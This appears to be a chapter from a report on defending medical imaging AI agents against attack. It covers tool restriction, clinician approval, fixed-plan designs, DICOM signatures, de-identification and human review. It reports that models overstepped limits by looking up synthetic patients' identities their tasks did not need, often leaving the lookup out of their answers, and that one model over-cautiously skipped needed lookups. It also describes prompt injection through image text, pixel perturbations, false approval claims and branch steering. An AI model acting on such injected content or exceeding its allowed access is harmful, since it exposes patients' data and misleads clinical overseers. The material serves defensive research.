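Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. Agents often break it. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call every tool it has, whether or not the current task needs it, and the user setting the task may not know enough about security to restrict it. In hospitals, the software that connects agents to health records usually grants broad access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes narrowing this access before each retrieval, so that an agent summarising one patient's heart problems can't open the rest of the record or anyone else's.

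To report on the transferred X-ray, our agent needs to read the film, the letter and last year's examination, and to save a draft. It doesn't need email, drug orders or other patients' files. If the hospital withholds those tools, neither small print in the margin nor a pixel perturbation can trigger them. In *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), such perturbations made small open agents carry out unwanted commands in 20.3% of 600 cases. Maksudov and colleagues restricted tools this way in their radiology viewer, where each agent gets only the tools for its type of task.

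Telling an agent not to use a tool is weaker than taking the tool away. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models a tool that returned the identities of synthetic patients, along with clinical tasks that didn't require them. They phrased each request in seven ways, six of which pushed the agent towards the identifiers. With no rule in the prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus looked up identities in 14–97% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 21%. The strictest rule lowered this to 1–7% for the first three and to zero for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary lookup, but under one rule it also skipped 15% of the lookups that other tasks did require. (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 now have successors.)

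The most effective phrasing falsely claimed that someone had already approved the access. Even with a rule in place, the first three models then made the unnecessary lookup 43–76% of the time. Hospital staff who read only the agent's answers would often not notice the lookup, because under the strictest rule the identifiers were absent from the final answer after 48–93% of these models' lookups.

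Lee and colleagues then added a check between the agent's request and the tool, and tested it on lookups that DeepSeek had proposed. When DeepSeek checked its own requests, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked them, it let through none of the unnecessary ones and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but only because it used the same labels that defined the right answer. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so their results are a best case.

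These tests used only text, and the pressure came from the user rather than from a planted document. A fixed rule should still work unchanged with images, because it doesn't depend on the image. The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which tools each task needs, so an agent may lack one it needs in an unusual case.

### Asking before acting

A hospital can also let an agent prepare an action but not carry it out. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes clinical agents whose draft orders, messages and referrals wait for a clinician's review. If small print on the X-ray made our agent draft a drug order, the clinician would probably wonder why a request to read an X-ray had produced one.

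A false report of clear lungs wouldn't look suspicious, because the user asked for a report and many genuine ones say the same thing. Human approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

One way to reduce the load is to let agents carry out low-risk steps without asking, and *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* expects future systems to do this. But software might easily class a report of normal findings as low-risk, since it starts no treatment and books no procedure. If the patient has a nodule, that report could be the most dangerous thing the agent produces, because it may end the investigation.

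### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

A stricter design assumes that an attacker will fool the model and limits what this can achieve. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted data:

1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that lists the tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
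2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from a document or image, a second model with no tools reads it and returns a value. The planner never sees this value.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data in it came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this can block a call that ordinary permissions would allow. An agent that may send email could, for instance, still be unable to send a patient's data to an address it found in an outside document.

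In symbols, let u be the user's request and let o₁, o₂ and so on be what the agent reads as it works. An ordinary agent M chooses each action from everything so far:

aₜ = M(u, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

With a fixed plan, the planner P first computes π = P(u), and then

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

The attacker may control some of the o's in both designs. Those o's could lead to any action the agent's tools allow in the first design, but can only select among the actions already written into π in the second.

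For the transferred X-ray, the plan might be to fetch the film, ask a VLM whether it shows a nodule, draft a report, and save it. The report would recommend a CT scan if the VLM answers "yes" and would be a normal report if it answers "no". Small print in the margin can't add a step that sends an email, but it can make the VLM answer "no". The software will then correctly follow the branch for a normal report.

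Restricting the VLM to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that searches files for invoices, with an isolated model returning only yes or no for each file. A malicious file can't pass a command through that answer, so at most it will be wrongly counted as an invoice. That is a small loss for an accounts department, but in radiology the answer is the diagnosis, so a malicious image that changes it causes a misdiagnosis.

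The table shows how the three measures would apply to our agent.

| What the attacker wants | Fewer tools | Approval | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the record to a stranger | The agent has no email tool | The clinician sees an unknown address | The plan contains no email |
| Order an unnecessary drug | The agent can't place orders | The clinician sees an order that nobody requested | The plan contains no order |
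| Get a normal report by adding small print | The agent may write reports | The draft looks ordinary | The plan contains a report, which is now wrong |
| Get a normal report by painting out the nodule | The agent may write reports | The draft matches the film | The plan contains a report, which is now wrong |

Checking where data came from doesn't help much with the last two rows, because everything in a genuine report also comes from the film. A hospital could still use the check to mark any report that depends on a disc from outside, so the radiologist knows which drafts deserve more care.

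### What a fixed plan costs when the agent uses its eyes

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for text-based office tasks, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

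On its first attempt, the protected version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model since superseded, completed 28% of the tasks that the unprotected version could do. It completed 57% when any of five attempts could count, but in practice someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked. The protected version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected version.

None of these tasks was medical. The drawback would probably be smaller for a medical agent that calls named functions, such as a function for fetching the previous X-ray, because the planner would have less to predict. Named functions also make security rules easier to write, because software can identify an order for a CT scan more reliably than it can identify the effect of a click on the screen.

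Foerster and colleagues also attacked their own design using what they call branch steering, which deceives the model that reads the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan told the agent to deal with cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the web page's code caught some of these advertisements but missed others. An attack using pixel perturbations got past both that comparison and a second model that checked the first.

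Branch steering affects a computer-using agent in the same way that false evidence affects a medical agent. The medical agent is harder to defend in one respect, because an X-ray, unlike a software interface, has no underlying code to compare with the image.

### Signing the image file

A digital signature lets the receiving hospital check whether a file has changed since someone signed it. Let H be a function that reduces a file x to a short fingerprint. The signer uses a secret key k to compute

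s = Sign(k, H(x))

and stores s with the file. Anyone with the matching public key K can then test a received file x′ by computing Verify(K, H(x′), s). If even one signed pixel differs, the fingerprint changes and the test fails.

This check doesn't rely on recognising a nodule or an attack. It is the only defence covered so far that works equally well against small print, a pixel perturbation and a painted-out nodule. It also produces no false alarms about rare diseases.

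The DICOM format has included signatures since 2001. In the current standard, DICOM (2026), one type of signature belongs to the technician or physician who approves an image. It confirms that the pixels are the same ones that person saw. Whether this helps with the transferred X-ray depends on when and how someone altered it:

| What happened to the X-ray | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone altered it on the disc | The signature fails |
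| Someone altered it and deleted the signature | The file is unsigned, like most genuine ones |
| Someone altered it before the technician signed it | The signature is valid |
| Someone with access to the signing key altered it and signed it again | The signature is valid |
| The X-ray is genuine but belongs to another patient | The signature is valid if the mix-up happened before signing |

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes the same limit for signed photographs in general, where valid credentials can document how a file was made but can't confirm that the event it shows took place. Signing the image inside the scanner at the moment of capture would leave the least time for tampering.

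The approval signature has to cover the pixels and any text the approver could check, such as text on the screen, but other text fields in the file may be unsigned. This gap matters more for an agent than for a radiologist, who may never see those fields. An agent might read them, and a false word in an image's metadata was enough to mislead the models that diagnosed skin lesions.

The model also rarely receives the signed file. In the viewer that Maksudov and colleagues used, software converts each DICOM image into an ordinary picture before it reaches the model, and the signature doesn't cover the new picture. The hospital therefore has to check the signature before the conversion and protect the image from then on.

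### Why so few images carry signatures

*CT-GAN* (2019) showed that the threat was practical. The researchers used a neural network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, convincingly enough to fool radiologists. They also tested a real hospital's network and found that its images travelled unencrypted. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, confirmed that its hospitals didn't turn on encryption because "it is not common practice".

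A 2020 overview, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (PACS are hospital image archives), found that very few scanners could digitally sign images. According to the overview, hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their equipment can't use them, and manufacturers don't add them because hospitals don't ask. These findings are several years old and don't include a count of signed images. Support for signatures is still optional in the 2026 DICOM standard. Systems that claim support must check the signatures they receive, but only "wherever possible".

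Unless signatures are widely adopted, an attacker can delete one from an image without arousing suspicion. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding hacked DICOM images* reports that the radiologist Desjardins recommends having receiving systems warn staff when a signature is missing or fails verification. These warnings would work well in a hospital where nearly every image is signed, but if almost none are, they would appear on almost every image and staff would soon ignore them.

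Signatures don't reduce the model's accuracy, but they create work for the hospital. Every device that signs needs a secret key and a certificate that must be renewed, and the 2020 overview found no accepted standard for managing these in image archives. For scanners that can't sign, it describes a small computer that signs each image on its way to the archive, though images are unprotected between the scanner and that computer. The cryptography is also ageing. The standard still accepts MD5 and SHA-1, old fingerprint functions for which an attacker can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Zhang, Ge and colleagues have drafted an update in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*.

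A watermark, which hides a signal in the pixels, is harder to remove than a signature. But it slightly degrades the image, and the overview found no common standard for it. An agent whose model was trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked images might also learn to respond to the watermark instead of the disease.

### Removing names and faces

Removing identifiers before the agent sees a record limits the damage from a successful attack, because the agent can't leak a name it never received. It also protects patients when a hospital sends images to a cloud model. For letters and notes, software searches the text for names, dates and numbers. The same software works unchanged on the letter on our disc, but it misses identifiers in three other places.

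The header of a DICOM file holds its text fields, which can include patient identifiers. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* reports that the DICOM standard defined more than 4,500 possible fields and that its instructions for removing identifiers covered about 350 of them. Some fields hold free text, and manufacturers can add private fields, so working from a list of known fields can't guarantee that every identifier is removed.

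Most ultrasound machines also print the patient's name into the image, where a text search won't find it. Software has to find the writing and cover it, and like defences against small print, it can miss faint text or hide useful labels. If the image uses lossy compression, editing and resaving it can reduce its quality. The overview describes a method that avoids this by changing only the small blocks of the image that contain the name.

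Someone could reconstruct a patient's face from a head CT scan, even if the file contains no text. Text search and OCR can't prevent this, because the identifying information is the shape of the head. Software could remove the face from the scan, but this isn't an option when the doctor needs to examine the eyes, the sinuses or a broken jaw.

These hidden identifiers also weaken the permission checks described above. A check like the one Lee and colleagues tested could refuse our agent's request to look up a patient's identity. But if the agent opens an ultrasound image for a legitimate reason, it also receives the patient's name. A log of tool calls would show only that the agent had opened an image.

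Removing identifiers can interfere with other safeguards. Covering a name changes the pixels, which invalidates the signature. The hospital therefore has to check the signature first, then remove the name and sign the new version. Removing dates and patient numbers also makes it harder to confirm that last year's X-ray belongs to the same person. DICOM has two options that partly solve these problems. One preserves the order of examinations, and the other stores the removed header fields in encrypted form inside the file. The agent could then work without the name, and the hospital's own software could restore it when filing the report.

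### What a human reviewer can see

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check highly critical decisions. A clinician who reviews an agent's work on a letter reads the same words as the agent, but may not see everything the agent reads in an image. Some models followed the faint and tiny commands that Clusmann and colleagues put in their images. The researchers describe these commands as not obvious to human observers, though they didn't measure how many readers would notice them.

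A radiologist can find a nodule despite small print on the image, but if someone has removed the nodule, the radiologist has to notice the forgery. In *CT-GAN*, three radiologists read 80 lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered some of them. The attack succeeded in 99.2% of cases where it added a cancer and in 95.8% where it removed one. A cancer-detection program that had won a major competition did no better than the radiologists.

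The researchers then explained the attack and showed the radiologists 20 more scans. The radiologists were now fooled by 70% of added cancers, but still by 90% of removed ones. This difference is unfortunate for our case. A suspicious reader can examine an added cancer, but a removed one leaves only apparently normal lung. The warning also made the radiologists doubt genuine scans. With three readers and 20 scans, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the radiologists consistently failed to spot removed cancers.

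A larger study tested wholly artificial X-rays. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 images, half of them fake. Before they knew the purpose of the study, only 7 of the 17 noticed that some of the ChatGPT-generated images were artificial, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75% on those images and 70% on chest X-rays from a specialised generator, and more experienced radiologists did no better.

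The radiologists' 75% accuracy is far too low for routine screening. If they were equally accurate on real and fake images, they would mistake one genuine X-ray in four for a fake. Models weren't a reliable substitute. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 85% and 83% on the ChatGPT images, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick scored below 60% (all four models are now old). GPT-4o had an advantage because it had made the fakes.

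These experiments measured whether people can spot an altered image. The radiologists had no AI report in front of them, so the experiments didn't measure deference, the tendency to accept a system's answer over one's own judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which experts often ignored useful advice from algorithms while lay people relied on it too much. If this holds in hospitals, a radiologist may be fairly willing to overrule our agent. The doctor who ordered the X-ray is less able to check the agent's answer, since they may read only the report and have less training in judging the image. The agent's explanation may not help them, because a model that accepts a false finding can then describe it as if it were visible in the image.

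A hospital can make radiologists less likely to defer to the agent by having them read the X-ray before they see its draft. The viewing software could also show the reviewer an enhanced version of the image and a list of any writing found in it, so that faint text is easier to notice. Neither measure can reveal a nodule that is no longer in the image, so the reviewer would need evidence from another source to detect it.

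Independent reading also uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save. The radiologists in *CT-GAN* spent about ten minutes on each scan, so one person would need eight hours to read 48 scans. A hospital could reserve the full procedure for unsigned images from outside and for normal reports that would end the investigation of a suspected cancer. The transferred X-ray meets both conditions.
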